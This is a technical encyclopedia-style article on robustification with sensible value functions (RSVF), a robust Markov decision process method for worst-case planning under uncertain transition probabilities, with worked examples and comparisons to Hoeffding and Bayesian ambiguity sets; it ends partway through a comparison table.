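# Robustification with sensible value functions (RSVF): worst-case planning with uncertain models, and the exploration method built on it

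## Planning when the transition probabilities are uncertain

Robustification with sensible value functions (RSVF) is a method for planning a series of decisions when limited data leave the consequences of each decision uncertain. It produces a policy, which is a rule for what to do in every situation, and a number that the policy's true performance should reach with high probability. Reazul Hasan Russel and Marek Petrik of the University of New Hampshire developed the method. Russel and Petrik (2018) named it in *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*. A longer paper, *Beyond Confidence Regions*, appeared first as a preprint by Petrik and Russell (2019), which spells Russel's name with a second l, and then at the 2019 NeurIPS machine-learning conference (Russel and Petrik, 2019).

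### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) models decisions made in steps. At each step the process is in some state s, the decision-maker takes an action a and collects a reward r(s, a), and the process moves at random to a next state. The transition probabilities p(s, a) give the chance of each next state and depend only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" refers to. For a mail-order firm, for example, the state could summarize a customer's past purchases, the action could be whether to send a catalogue, and the reward could be the profit until the next mailing date.

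The formal definition in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) also includes an initial distribution p₀ over states and a discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ.

A policy π assigns an action to each state. Its return, ρ(π, P), is the expected discounted reward from the initial distribution onward when the transition probabilities are P. The value function v gives the same quantity for each starting state separately, so the return is the average of v weighted by p₀. For the best policy, v satisfies the Bellman equation:

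v(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ p(s, a)·v ]

Here p(s, a)·v is the sum, over next states, of the probability of reaching each state times its value. The value of a state is the largest sum of immediate reward and discounted future value that any action gives. Applying the right-hand side to any two guesses at v reduces the largest gap between them to at most γ times its previous size, so applying it repeatedly from any starting guess converges to the single solution. This procedure is value iteration, the basic form of dynamic programming. The actions that attain the maximum once the values have converged make up an optimal policy.

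### Why estimated probabilities mislead a planner

All of this requires knowing the transition probabilities p. Often the only evidence about them is a fixed log of past transitions, because experiments are too slow or expensive. Petrik and Russell give medical care, agriculture and robotics as examples. Planning from such a log is called batch, or offline, reinforcement learning. The obvious approach is to count how often each next state followed each state and action, turn the counts into frequencies, and solve the resulting MDP as if it were the true one.

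The frequencies are unbiased, but their errors don't average out in planning, because the planner maximizes over them. Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates*, give a minimal example with one state and two actions, both with random rewards that average zero. With n observations of each action, the two estimated averages scatter around zero with variance 1/n. The planner picks the action with the larger estimate. That estimate is positive on average (about 0.56/√n if the errors are normal and independent), so the planner overestimates the value of its plan, which is actually zero.

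The same paper measured the effect on real data from a catalogue firm with 1.72 million customers, using an MDP with 64 states. Estimates for the firm's existing mailing policy had hardly any bias, averaging $28.65 per customer across 250 subsamples, compared with $28.54 for the full data. But when the researchers used about 1.6 million observations to choose an optimized policy, its apparent value exceeded its value on held-out data by about 6.3% of the true optimum of $33.59. Using held-out data corrects the value estimate but doesn't improve the policy, which still reflects the errors that the optimization favoured.

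*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) gives a more extreme example. There are 1,000 actions, each of which gives a reward of 0 or 1. The first gives 1 with probability 0.99, and the log contains 10,000 trials of it. Each of the others gives 1 with probability 0.01, and the log contains one trial of each. Almost certainly, at least one of the 999 bad actions gave 1 on its only trial and so has an average of 1, while the good action's average is below 1 because it failed at least once. A planner that picks the action with the highest average therefore almost always picks a bad one. The same problem can arise in an MDP because the planner chooses among whole policies, whose number grows exponentially with the number of states, and most logs cover only a few of them well.

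Buckman and colleagues attribute the failure to an asymmetry between underestimating and overestimating a policy's value. Underestimates do little harm as long as at least one good policy is not underestimated, but a large overestimate of any single policy can cause the planner to choose it. The chosen policy then tends to do worse than estimated, which statisticians call the optimizer's curse. Ou and Bi (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, point out that in sequential problems the skewed belief persists over the whole planning period. The natural correction is to judge each policy by how badly it might plausibly do.

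### Posterior, value at risk and the safe return estimate

The Bayesian way to measure plausibility is to treat the unknown transition probabilities as random, start with a prior distribution over them, and combine it with the data to get a posterior. For one state and action with finitely many next states, the usual prior is a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over probability vectors with one positive parameter for each next state. Each observed transition updates the distribution by adding one to the parameter of the state it reached. The posterior mean of each probability is its parameter divided by the sum of all the parameters.

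Russel and Petrik illustrate their 2019 paper with a small example. A single action in state s₁ leads to one of three next states. The true probabilities, which the planner does not know, are (0.3, 0.2, 0.5). The prior is Dirichlet(1, 1, 1), which is uniform over all probability vectors. In ten observed transitions, three go to the first state, two to the second and five to the third. The posterior is Dirichlet(4, 3, 6), with mean (0.31, 0.23, 0.46). The observed frequencies happen to equal the true probabilities.

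Suppose the next states are worth 0, 0 and 1, and ignore rewards and discounting for this step. The value of acting in s₁ is then p·v, which equals the third probability. Merging the first two outcomes shows that the third probability's posterior is Beta(6, 7), the two-outcome version of the Dirichlet, with mean 6/13, or 0.46, and standard deviation 0.13. This state and action are the only uncertain pair in the example. If there were several, the planner would have to divide its allowance for error among them.

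How low might the value be? Value at risk (VaR) answers with a quantile. Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2024), in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define the VaR of a random quantity X at level α as the largest t for which X reaches or exceeds t with probability at least 1 − α. In the example the VaR at level 0.1 is about 0.29: given the data, there is a 90% chance that the third probability is at least that large. (Conventions vary. Benyamine and colleagues attach the level to the confidence, so their 0.9 is the 0.1 used here.)

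Applying value at risk to whole policies gives the percentile criterion, which Erick Delage and Shie Mannor studied in 2010. It selects the policy π whose return ρ(π, P) has the highest value at risk when P follows the posterior. This accounts only for uncertainty about the model, because ρ is an expected return that already averages over the random transitions. If the value at risk at level 0.05 is −1, the expected return is −1 or lower for 5% of the models. This does not directly measure how often a single run ends badly.

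Optimizing the percentile criterion is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the problem is easy in the special case where the rewards are uncertain and have a Gaussian prior. For uncertain transitions, it reports only that global search has found useful solutions in practice.

RSVF settles for a lower bound on the criterion. Russel and Petrik call a number ρ̃(π) a safe return estimate for the policy π, with probability 1 − δ, if

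Pr[ ρ̃(π) ≤ ρ(π, P*) given the data ] ≥ 1 − δ

where P* stands for the true transition probabilities. This amounts to requiring that ρ̃(π) be no higher than the VaR of the return at level δ. In the example every number up to 0.29 is safe at the 90% level, zero included. Safety by itself is thus cheap: the smallest reward in the problem divided by 1 − γ is a safe estimate for any policy whatever. The difficulty lies in getting an estimate that is safe and also high. The practical use is plain enough. If the estimate for a new policy falls short of what the present one earns, the people responsible can keep the present policy, collect more data or build a better model.

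RSVF gives only the Bayesian guarantee defined above, which treats the data as fixed and the model as random. We keep the ten observed transitions, imagine drawing many probability vectors from Dirichlet(4, 3, 6), and ask in what share of them the estimate holds. For a frequentist guarantee, we instead fix the true vector (0.3, 0.2, 0.5), imagine collecting many fresh sets of ten transitions, compute a new estimate from each, and ask in what share of the datasets the estimate stays below the truth. This guarantee needs no prior and must hold whatever the true vector is. The Bayesian guarantee can use real prior knowledge, but it is only as trustworthy as the prior.

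### Robust MDPs

Dynamic programming cannot optimize value at risk directly. Benyamine and colleagues considered risk measures that depend only on the probability distribution of the return and never give a lower score to a return that is higher under every model. They proved that dynamic programming is valid for only three of these measures: the average over models, the best case and the worst case. The worst case is the cautious one, so planners who want a tractable lower bound have generally used it.

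A robust MDP replaces the single vector p(s, a) with a set of candidate vectors, called the ambiguity set. An imagined adversary, usually called "nature", picks the vector from this set that lowers the decision-maker's return most, and the planner looks for the policy with the best return against this adversary. Ou and Bi trace the idea to work on "imprecisely known parameters" in the 1970s. The modern form dates from 2005, when Garud Iyengar and, independently, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui extended value iteration to robust MDPs.

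Their extension depends on a condition called rectangularity. An ambiguity set is rectangular if the adversary chooses separately for each state and action, so that a choice in one place never limits the choice in another. Without some such condition, solving a robust MDP is NP-hard. Rectangularity makes the resulting policies cautious, because the adversary can impose the worst outcomes everywhere at once, which would rarely happen by chance. A milder version lets the adversary choose state by state, before seeing the action, and generally leads to less conservative policies. RSVF uses the stricter version, in which the adversary can respond to each action.

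With a rectangular set, which we can write P(s, a), the Bellman equation gains one inner step:

v(s) = max over a of min over p in P(s, a) of [ r(s, a) + γ p·v ]

This is the robust Bellman update. Like the ordinary update, it converges when applied repeatedly, and its solution is the robust value function. Averaging that function over p₀ gives the robust return, the lowest return the chosen policy earns under any model in the set.

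Russel and Petrik use sets that contain every probability vector whose L1 distance (the sum of the absolute differences between entries) from a central vector is at most ψ. They chose this shape because fast algorithms exist for it. The adversary does the most damage by moving probability from the most valuable next states to the least valuable one. Each unit moved counts twice in the distance, once where it leaves and once where it arrives, so the adversary can move at most ψ/2. In the running example, with the centre at the posterior mean and ψ = 0.2, the adversary moves 0.1 away from the third state, which lowers the value from 0.46 to a worst case of 0.36.

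That is still above 0.29, so the estimate isn't safe at the 90% level and the set is too small. A set that contains the true model with probability 1 − δ is always large enough, because the worst-case value over the set can exceed the true value only when the set doesn't contain the true model. But a larger set lowers the estimate and makes the policy more conservative, and the estimate can be safe even if the set doesn't contain the true model.

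The method's name comes from this last point. The robust update uses the ambiguity set only through the products p·v, and the only v that matters at the end of planning is the robust value function of the policy that the planner returns. The worst case has to be low enough for that function, but not for every possible function. This function isn't known in advance, but the planner can keep a short list of candidates, the sensible value functions, which the 2019 paper describes as "a few reasonable value functions". Robustification means sizing and placing the ambiguity set so that its worst case is a safe bound for each function on the list.

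### Exploration and regret

Everything so far assumes a fixed log. When a learner can still act in its environment, each action both earns reward and yields information. Exploration means trying actions whose results are uncertain in order to learn about them, at the risk of earning less in the meantime. Russel (2019), in *A Short Survey on Probabilistic Reinforcement Learning*, measures this loss by regret, which is the return of the optimal policy minus the return of the policy the learner followed, summed over all episodes. A common strategy is optimism, which plans for the best case in a set of plausible models, replacing the "min" in the robust update with a "max". Optimism in the face of sensible value functions (OFVF), the 2019 exploration method that grew out of RSVF, uses this strategy.

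## Confidence regions as sets of plausible models, up to 2018

Until 2018, planners usually sized an ambiguity set by making it a confidence region. To be 95% sure of a policy's return, they built a set that contained the true transition probabilities with 95% probability, then planned for its worst member.

The resulting estimate is safe because the minimum over a set that contains the true model can't exceed the true return.

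The bound also holds for every policy at once, which matters because the planner chooses a policy after seeing the estimates. Because all the lower bounds hold together, the highest one is still a valid lower bound, whereas choosing the highest of many noisy estimates leads to the optimizer's curse.

A rectangular set has a separate region for each state and action, so S states and A actions give SA regions, and all of them must contain their true vectors at the same time. The usual tool is the union bound, by which the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. If each region fails to contain its true vector with probability at most δ/(SA), the probability that at least one region fails is at most δ.

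### Sets built from data

Early work on robust MDPs confined the transition probabilities to a region fixed in advance, without a method for choosing it. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002), the technical report behind the 2005 article, derives the region from data. It measures how far a probability vector p lies from the observed frequencies p̂ by relative entropy, the sum over next states of p log(p/p̂). When the number of observations n is large, 2n times the relative entropy between the true probabilities and the observed frequencies approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with S − 1 degrees of freedom. A quantile of that distribution determines the size of the region.

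In the running example, the 90% quantile is 4.61, so the region contains every vector within relative entropy 0.23 of the frequencies. Within this region, the third probability can be as low as about 0.17. That figure relies on a large-sample approximation, and ten transitions is a small sample. The region also excludes any next state that never appears in the log, because giving it positive probability makes the relative entropy infinite.

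Iyengar credits these sets to concurrent work by Nilim and El Ghaoui, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*. Iyengar's main contribution was to prove that the robust Bellman equation gives the correct worst-case value when the set is rectangular. In a robust MDP, the adversary may pick a different probability vector each time the process returns to a state, whereas the real probabilities are unknown but fixed. Iyengar proved that this freedom makes no difference if the policy always takes the same action in the same state, because the worst case for such a policy is a single fixed model.

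Iyengar tested the method on randomly generated stopping problems, in which the decision-maker either stops and collects a reward or pays to continue. With 95% regions, the robust policy earned about 15% less than the ordinary policy when the estimated model was correct, but its worst-case value was more than 2.5 times as high. The worst-case comparison favours the robust policy by construction, because both worst cases are taken over the set of models it was optimized for. Iyengar also applied the 95% level to each state separately. With 100 states and independent errors, all 100 regions would contain the truth only about 0.6% of the time, so later formulas divide δ by the number of regions.

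In *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2013), Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem start from an observed history of the process, derive a region that contains the unknown parameters with probability 1 − β, and find the policy with the best worst-case performance over that region.

### The Hoeffding set

Russel and Petrik mainly compare against a region that needs neither a prior nor a large sample. It is an L1 ball around the observed frequencies. Its radius comes from a concentration inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to be from its expected value. In *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016), Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow took the inequality from a 2003 report by Tsachy Weissman and colleagues. Russel and Petrik's preprint includes a simpler proof that shows where each part of the formula comes from.

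Take one state and action with n observed transitions. The differences between the frequencies p̂ and the true vector p* add up to zero, so the positive differences have the same total as the negative ones. The L1 distance is therefore twice the total of the positive differences:

‖p̂ − p*‖₁ = 2 · max over Q of [ p̂(Q) − p*(Q) ]

where Q ranges over subsets of the next states and p(Q) is the probability of landing in Q. For any one subset, p̂(Q) is an average of n independent observations, each 1 if the transition landed in Q and 0 if it didn't. Hoeffding's inequality says that such an average exceeds its expected value by t or more with probability at most exp(−2nt²). An L1 distance of ψ corresponds to t = ψ/2, which gives exp(−nψ²/2).

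The subset with the largest gap isn't known in advance, so the proof has to cover all of them. There are 2^S − 2 subsets, leaving out the empty set and the full set, for which the gap is always zero. By the union bound,

Pr[ ‖p̂ − p*‖₁ ≥ ψ ] ≤ (2^S − 2) · exp(−nψ²/2)

Rounding 2^S − 2 up to 2^S, setting the right-hand side equal to δ/(SA) and solving for ψ gives the radius of the Hoeffding set:

ψ = √( (2/n) · log(SA · 2^S / δ) )

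In the running example, δ is 0.1, n is 10 and S is 3. Only one state and action is uncertain, so the factor SA is 1 and the radius is √(0.2 · log 80), or about 0.94. The adversary can move probability equal to half the radius, 0.47, out of the third state. That state's observed frequency is 0.5, so the lower bound is about 0.03, far below the value at risk of 0.29. If the planner also had to allow for errors in the other two states, the radius would be 1.05 and the lower bound would be zero, which holds without any data.

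The logarithm turns 2^S into S log 2, so for a fixed n the radius grows roughly as the square root of the number of states. (Russel and Petrik wrote "linearly" in the February 2019 preprint and corrected it in the NeurIPS version.) To keep the radius constant, the number of transitions observed from each state-action pair must grow about in proportion to S. The number of pairs also grows in proportion to S, so the total number of transitions must grow about as S². With 100 states, 10 actions and δ = 0.1, a radius of 0.2 requires about 3,900 transitions from every pair, or 3.9 million in total. With 200 states it requires almost 15 million.

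Some inequalities are sharper than the union bound over 2^S subsets. *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions* (Mardia, Jiao and colleagues, 2018) improves a standard bound on relative entropy at every sample size, with the largest gains when there are many possible outcomes, and discusses how to use it to tighten L1 bounds. But a better inequality can only help so much. Suppose 100 next states are equally likely and the log holds 1,000 transitions from one state and action. The observed frequencies then lie at an average L1 distance of about 0.25 from the true probabilities. The Hoeffding radius for a single pair at the 90% level is 0.38, so even a perfect inequality would shrink the radius by no more than about a third. Most of the radius's growth with S reflects actual estimation error, which adds up across many small probabilities.

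### A smaller set for monotone value functions

Much larger savings are possible if the planner knows something about the value function. Suppose the states have a known order from least to most valuable, as they might when the state is a stock level or a patient's health. The expected value p·v then depends only on the probabilities of landing at or above each position in the order. An overestimate of p·v requires an overestimate of at least one of these probabilities. The proof therefore has to cover fewer than S subsets instead of almost 2^S, and the radius becomes

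ψ = √( (2/n) · log(S²A / δ) )

In the running example the values (0, 0, 1) are in order. The radius falls to 0.82 and the lower bound rises to 0.09.

With 100 equally likely next states and 1,000 transitions, the monotone radius for a single state-action pair is only 0.12. The observed frequencies are typically 0.25 from the true probabilities in L1 distance, so this ball almost never contains the true vector. Its worst case is still a valid lower bound for any value function that respects the order, which was an early sign that a set can be safe without being a confidence region. In their preprint, Russel and Petrik state the result as a bound on the L1 distance itself. This example contradicts that bound, and their argument supports only the claim about monotone value functions.

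The planner also has to enforce the order, for example by building value functions only from monotone components. Russel and Petrik concede that the assumption is restrictive. They use the monotone set mainly to see how much a better concentration inequality could help, and in their experiments they apply it even where the value function is not guaranteed to be monotone.

### Optimizing the percentile directly

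Delage and Mannor's *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration* (2007) started from a percentile criterion instead of a confidence region. It proposed the criterion as a compromise between optimistic and pessimistic views of an uncertain model. The level δ sets the balance between them. In the running example, the value at risk is 0.46 (the median) at δ = 0.5, 0.29 at δ = 0.1 and 0.17 at δ = 0.01.

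Three years later, Delage and Mannor (2010) gave the full treatment in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, which separated the tractable cases from the intractable ones. The problem is tractable when rewards are Gaussian, because each policy's return is then Gaussian too. Its percentile is the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, which convex optimization can handle. Delage and Mannor also proved that the general problem is NP-hard.

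For transitions with Dirichlet posteriors they used an approximation. Fix a policy, let P̄ be its posterior mean transition matrix, and let Δ be the unknown error, so that the true matrix is P̄ + Δ. With r the vector of rewards and X = (I − γP̄)⁻¹, the value function expands as

v = Xr + γXΔXr + γ²XΔXΔXr + …

The first term is the value in the average model. The second averages to zero over the posterior, because Δ does. The third contains products of errors, so its average depends on the posterior variances and covariances and is generally not zero. Delage and Mannor drop the later terms and choose the policy that maximizes the average of the first three, weighted by the initial distribution.

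The method corrects the expected return for uncertainty about the model, but the result is still an expected return. As data accumulate, the posterior narrows and the percentile approaches the mean, so the chosen policy is close to the best one for the percentile criterion. With little data, the two can differ a lot. In the one-step running example, the value is linear in the probabilities, so the correction vanishes and the method scores the action at the posterior mean of 0.46, well above its value at risk of 0.29. The method gives a policy but no safe return estimate, whereas a robust MDP with a large enough set gives both.

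### Replacing a policy only when improvement is assured

Often a policy is already in use, and its owners want to know whether a new one would do better. Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow call a new policy safe if its true return is at least that of the existing policy, the baseline. Under the standard test, the new policy counts as safe if its lowest return over the confidence region is higher than the baseline's highest return over the same region.

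Petrik and colleagues show that this test can reject an obvious improvement. In their example, both policies pass through a state worth either +10 or −10, depending on the unknown model, and the new policy also earns 1 beforehand. The new policy fails the test because its lowest return, −9, is below the baseline's highest, +10, even though it earns 1 more than the baseline under either model.

Their alternative compares the two policies under the same model, and looks for the policy that solves

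max over π of min over P of [ ρ(π, P) − ρ(π_B, P) ]

where π_B is the baseline. The answer is never negative, because keeping the baseline gives zero, so the solution is safe whenever the region contains the true model.

The best policy may have to randomize. Suppose the baseline earns 2 under model 1 and 1 under model 2. Action A earns 3 under model 1 and 1 under model 2, while action B earns 2 under both. Neither action guarantees an improvement, because each only matches the baseline under one of the models. Choosing A or B with equal probability improves on the baseline by 0.5 on average under either model.

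Ordinary robust planning with a rectangular set is tractable, but here the adversary's choices affect two returns at once, and Petrik and colleagues proved that even finding the worst model for a fixed policy is NP-hard. Their practical algorithm assumes that the transition probabilities for the baseline's actions are known exactly. This makes the baseline's return a constant and reduces the problem to an ordinary robust MDP. The assumption is reasonable when the baseline generated the data, but the safety guarantee depends on it.

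The algorithm was tested on a grid problem modelled on customers using a website, with results averaged over 40 runs. With few samples, it clearly beat both the standard test and planning with the estimated model. Planning with the estimated model often did much worse than keeping the baseline. In a second problem, trading energy with a battery, the algorithm was again best in most cases, though over only five runs. Because the physics of the battery is known, only the transitions among 10 price states were uncertain, so far less data was needed than for the full set of 1,000 state-action pairs.

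### The Bayesian credible region

All the L1 balls so far are frequentist and make no use of a prior. As a stepping stone to RSVF, Russel and Petrik built the Bayesian counterpart, which they abbreviate BCI. They centre the ball on the posterior mean p̄ and give it the smallest radius ψ for which

Pr[ ‖p* − p̄‖₁ > ψ given the data ] < δ/(SA)

There is no closed formula for this radius, so they estimate it by simulation, separately for each state and action:

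1. Draw a large number m of probability vectors from the posterior. Russel and Petrik use 1,000.
2. Average them to get the centre.
3. Compute the L1 distance of each vector from the centre, and sort the distances from smallest to largest.
4. Take the distance at position (1 − δ/(SA))·m as the radius.

With 1,000 draws and a single uncertain pair at the 90% level, the radius is the 900th smallest distance. The draws can come from a Dirichlet posterior or from a more elaborate model fitted with general-purpose sampling software. The same steps work for other measures of distance without proving a new inequality. Russel and Petrik assume that there are enough draws to make the sampling error negligible. This assumption is harder to satisfy when there are more pairs. With 100 pairs and δ = 0.1, for example, only one draw in 1,000 lies beyond each pair's radius.

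For the Dirichlet(4, 3, 6) posterior of the running example, the radius is about 0.5, just over half the radius of the Hoeffding set. The adversary can move 0.25 out of the third state, which lowers its probability from the posterior mean of 0.46 to about 0.21. This is much better than 0.03 but still below 0.29, because the ball has to contain the true vector whichever way it differs from the centre, while only errors in the third probability affect the value.

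## RSVF in 2018 and 2019: fitting the set of models to the value function

In the running example, RSVF can raise the bound from the credible region's 0.21 to 0.29, the value at risk. It drops the requirement that the set of models contain the true model, and fits the set's size and position to the value functions that come up during planning.

### When the planner knows the value function

Take one state and action, and suppose that the planner already knows v, the values of the next states. The unknown vector p* then matters only through a single number, p*·v. The highest safe lower bound on that number is its value at risk:

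g(v) = the largest g for which Pr[ p*·v ≥ g given the data ] ≥ 1 − δ/(SA)

As with the credible region, δ/(SA) is this pair's share of the allowed error. The reward can be left out because it is certain and adds the same amount to both sides of the comparison. In the running example, g(v) is 0.29 for v = (0, 0, 1).

The planner can find g(v) from posterior samples without a formula. It computes p·v for each of the 1,000 posterior draws and sorts the results. At the 90% level, g(v) is the 101st smallest, because 900 draws lie at or above it. For a new value function, the planner can reuse the draws and only has to recompute p·v and sort again. Sorting by p·v counts only errors that change the value, unlike the sorting by distance used for the credible region.

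Lobo and colleagues later built a planning method on this number alone, with no ambiguity set. Russel and Petrik kept the robust MDP, so they needed a set whose worst case equals g(v). Many sets qualify. The largest is the half-space of all models worth at least g(v):

P*(v) = { p : p·v ≥ g(v) }

In their NeurIPS paper, Russel and Petrik call this the optimal ambiguity set for v, and note that any set that gives the exact bound must be a subset of it. The smallest such sets contain one model. In the running example, that model can be (0.40, 0.31, 0.29) or any other vector whose third probability is 0.29.

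If the bound only has to be safe, the half-space that matters is the opposite one:

K(v) = { p : p·v ≤ g(v) }

A set gives a safe bound for v exactly when at least one of its members lies in K(v). If it has such a member, the worst case over the set is no higher than that member's value, which is at most g(v). Conversely, if the worst case is safe, it is at most g(v), so the worst model lies in K(v). Russel (2021) restates the method in the doctoral dissertation *Learning to Act with Robustness* and describes K(v) as "almost a complement" of the optimal set. The two half-spaces share only their boundary, the hyperplane p·v = g(v). A set that stays inside P*(v) and touches this boundary is both safe and exact.

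### The value function depends on the set

In practice the planner gets v by solving the robust MDP, which requires already having a set of models. Russel and Petrik call this a "dependency loop" in their February 2019 preprint.

Adding values to the running example shows the loop. State s₁ can lead back to itself, to s₂ or to s₃. Suppose s₂ is worth 0, s₃ is worth 10, acting in s₁ earns no immediate reward, and γ is 0.9. In the posterior-mean model s₁ is worth 5.7, so the next-state values are (5.7, 0, 10). A planner that builds a cautious set for these values will get a lower value for s₁. Because s₁ is one of its own next states, this changes the next-state values, and the set no longer fits them. The set and the values agree only when s₁ is worth about 4.0. For v = (4.0, 0, 10), the value at risk of p·v is about 4.4, and multiplying by 0.9 gives about 4.0 again.

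With one uncertain state, a planner could simply search for that number. In a larger MDP, the value of each state can depend on the sets at many other states, each set has to suit a vector of values, and the best actions may change during the search.

### Why the planner can't intersect the half-spaces

One way to break the loop would be to keep only the models that lie in P*(v) for every possible v. The resulting set wouldn't depend on any particular value function, but it isn't safe in general.

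A small example shows what goes wrong. Suppose the data leave only three possible models for a state and action with three next states:

| Model | Transition probabilities | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0.4, 0.6) | 8% |
| B | (0.4, 0, 0.6) | 8% |
| C | (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | 84% |

At the 90% level, the value at risk of the first probability is 0.4, because only model A gives less, and its 8% is within the 10% allowance. The value at risk of the second probability is also 0.4, because only B gives less. For the third it is 0.2. The intersection contains only C, since no other vector meets all three bounds.

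Now suppose the next states are worth (1, 1, 0). Model C gives 0.8, which is the worst case over the intersection. But A and B each give only 0.4, and together they have a probability of 16%, so the bound of 0.8 is too high with a probability that exceeds the allowance.

Over any fixed set, the worst case for v₁ + v₂ is at least the sum of the worst cases for v₁ and v₂, which makes the worst case a concave function of v. Value at risk can break this rule because it leaves out a small enough risk in v₁ and a different small risk in v₂, while the sum is exposed to both. In the example, the two values at risk add up to 0.8, but the value at risk of the sum is 0.4. Whenever the rule fails like this, every model in the intersection has too high a value under v₁ + v₂.

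*Near-Optimal Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gupta, 2015; accepted by *Management Science* in 2018) determines when a smallest safe set exists. It studies decisions that must satisfy a constraint, such as a limit on the chance of running out of stock, when the probabilities in the constraint are uncertain. The set must protect each constraint separately with posterior probability 1 − ε, and a constraint may be any concave function of the probabilities. Gupta proved that a smallest convex set with this property exists if and only if value at risk is convex in v. (The paper uses upper quantiles because its constraints limit losses. For the lower quantiles used here, the condition is concavity.) The proof resembles the example above. If the condition fails, a smallest set would have to lie inside two half-spaces whose intersection is unsafe.

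With a Dirichlet posterior, the condition always holds when there are two possible outcomes, but it fails for some datasets when there are three or more. So a planner can't rely on the intersection in an MDP where an action can lead to three or more states.

The problem shrinks as data accumulate. The posterior becomes approximately normal, and the value at risk of p·v approaches the mean of p·v minus a multiple of its standard deviation, which is concave in v. Gupta showed that an ellipsoid around the posterior mean is then essentially the smallest safe set. Credible regions stay larger than this ellipsoid however much data there is. At the 90% level, the theorem implies that they are about 1.7 times as large in at least one direction with three next states, and about 8.5 times with 100. The factor grows roughly as the square root of the number of next states.

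Whether the set can be smaller than a confidence region depends on the shape of the constraint. If the set must also guarantee one particular convex quadratic constraint, it has to be about as large as a confidence region. A Bellman update allows a smaller set because p·v is linear in p.

Gupta also constructed sets that are safe for any amount of data. For a Dirichlet posterior with mean m and parameters that add up to τ, one of them contains every p for which

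Σ mⱼ log(mⱼ/pⱼ) ≤ log(1/ε)/τ

The limit on the right doesn't depend on the number of next states, and the set is safe for each v separately. With ε = δ/(SA), it could therefore work in a robust MDP even when v is unknown. In the running example, however, it gives a lower bound of about 0.20 for v = (0, 0, 1), slightly worse than the credible region's 0.21. It has an advantage when there are more states. Russel and Petrik considered Gupta's setting "markedly different" from theirs and chose to make their set safe only for the value functions that arise in planning.

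### The algorithm

RSVF keeps a list of candidate value functions and lengthens it until the sets are safe for the value function they produce:

1. Pick an initial value function and put it on the list. In the 2018 version, this is the value function of the best policy in the posterior-mean model.
2. For each state and action, compute g(v) for every candidate v. Then find the smallest L1 ball that touches K(v) for every candidate. This ball is called L.
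3. Solve the robust MDP with these balls as ambiguity sets. The solution is a policy and its robust value function v̂.
4. For each state and action, check whether the ball touches K(v̂), which means checking whether the worst case of p·v̂ over the ball is at most g(v̂). If every ball passes, return the policy and the average of v̂ over the initial distribution. Otherwise, add v̂ to the list and go back to step 2.

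The check in step 4 adds little computation because solving the robust MDP already produces the worst case for every state-action pair. The only new work is sorting the posterior draws by p·v̂. All pairs share one list of candidates, so a failure at one pair adds a candidate that every ball must accommodate. If the loop stops, the bound is safe with probability at least 1 − δ. The loop is not guaranteed to stop, so the implementation switches to the credible region after 100 rounds.

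Step 2 is a linear program. Let the candidates be v₁, …, v_k, and let θ and ψ be the centre and radius of the ball. For each candidate i, the program also chooses a model qᵢ at which the ball touches K(vᵢ). With j running over the next states, the problem is:

minimize ψ

subject to, for every candidate i,

- qᵢ·vᵢ ≤ g(vᵢ)
- −uᵢⱼ ≤ qᵢⱼ − θⱼ ≤ uᵢⱼ for every j
- Σⱼ uᵢⱼ ≤ ψ

where θ and all the qᵢ are probability vectors. The first constraint places qᵢ in K(vᵢ). The other two keep it within L1 distance ψ of the centre, with uᵢⱼ standing in for the absolute difference so that everything stays linear. With S next states, the program has (2k + 1)S + 1 variables. That is 16 for two candidates and three next states, and 2,101 for ten candidates and 100 next states, for each state and action. Russel mentions coordinate minimization, which optimizes a few variables at a time, as a way to speed it up.

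Each qᵢ is a pessimistic model for one candidate, and the centre θ lies between these models. Unlike the centres of the Hoeffding set and the credible region, θ is not an estimate of the true model, and it can be far from the bulk of the posterior.

### Two candidates in the running example

Russel and Petrik illustrate the ball with two value functions for the posterior Dirichlet(4, 3, 6). The third state has the highest value under v₁ = (0, 0, 1) and the lowest under v₂ = (2, 1, 0).

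K(v₁) contains the models whose third probability is at most 0.29. For v₂, the relevant quantity is 2p₁ + p₂, which has a posterior mean of 11/13 (0.85) and a standard deviation of 3/13 (0.23). A normal approximation gives a value at risk of 11/13 − 1.28 × 3/13 ≈ 0.55, and numerical integration gives the same figure.

The two half-spaces don't overlap. Since 2p₁ + p₂ is at least p₁ + p₂, which equals 1 − p₃, a model in K(v₂) must have p₃ of at least 0.45. A model in K(v₁) has p₃ of at most 0.29. Turning a model in one set into a model in the other therefore means moving at least 0.16 of probability, which is an L1 distance of at least 0.32. A ball that touches both sets needs a radius of at least half that distance, 0.16.

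A ball of exactly this radius exists. One possible centre is (0, 0.63, 0.37), halfway between (0, 0.71, 0.29) in K(v₁) and (0, 0.55, 0.45) in K(v₂). With a radius of 0.16, the adversary can move 0.08 of probability. Under v₁ it moves this out of the third state, which lowers the value to 0.29. Under v₂ it moves this from the second state to the third, which lowers the value to 0.55. Both worst cases equal the values at risk. Other centres also work, because up to 0.08 of probability could shift from the second state to the first without changing the radius or either worst case.

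The table compares this ball with the earlier sets. The third row is an intermediate step that separates the two sources of improvement. Its ball is still centred at the posterior mean, but is just large enough to touch both half-spaces.

| Set | Radius | Worst case for (0, 0, 1) | Worst case for (2, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding set | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Credible region | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
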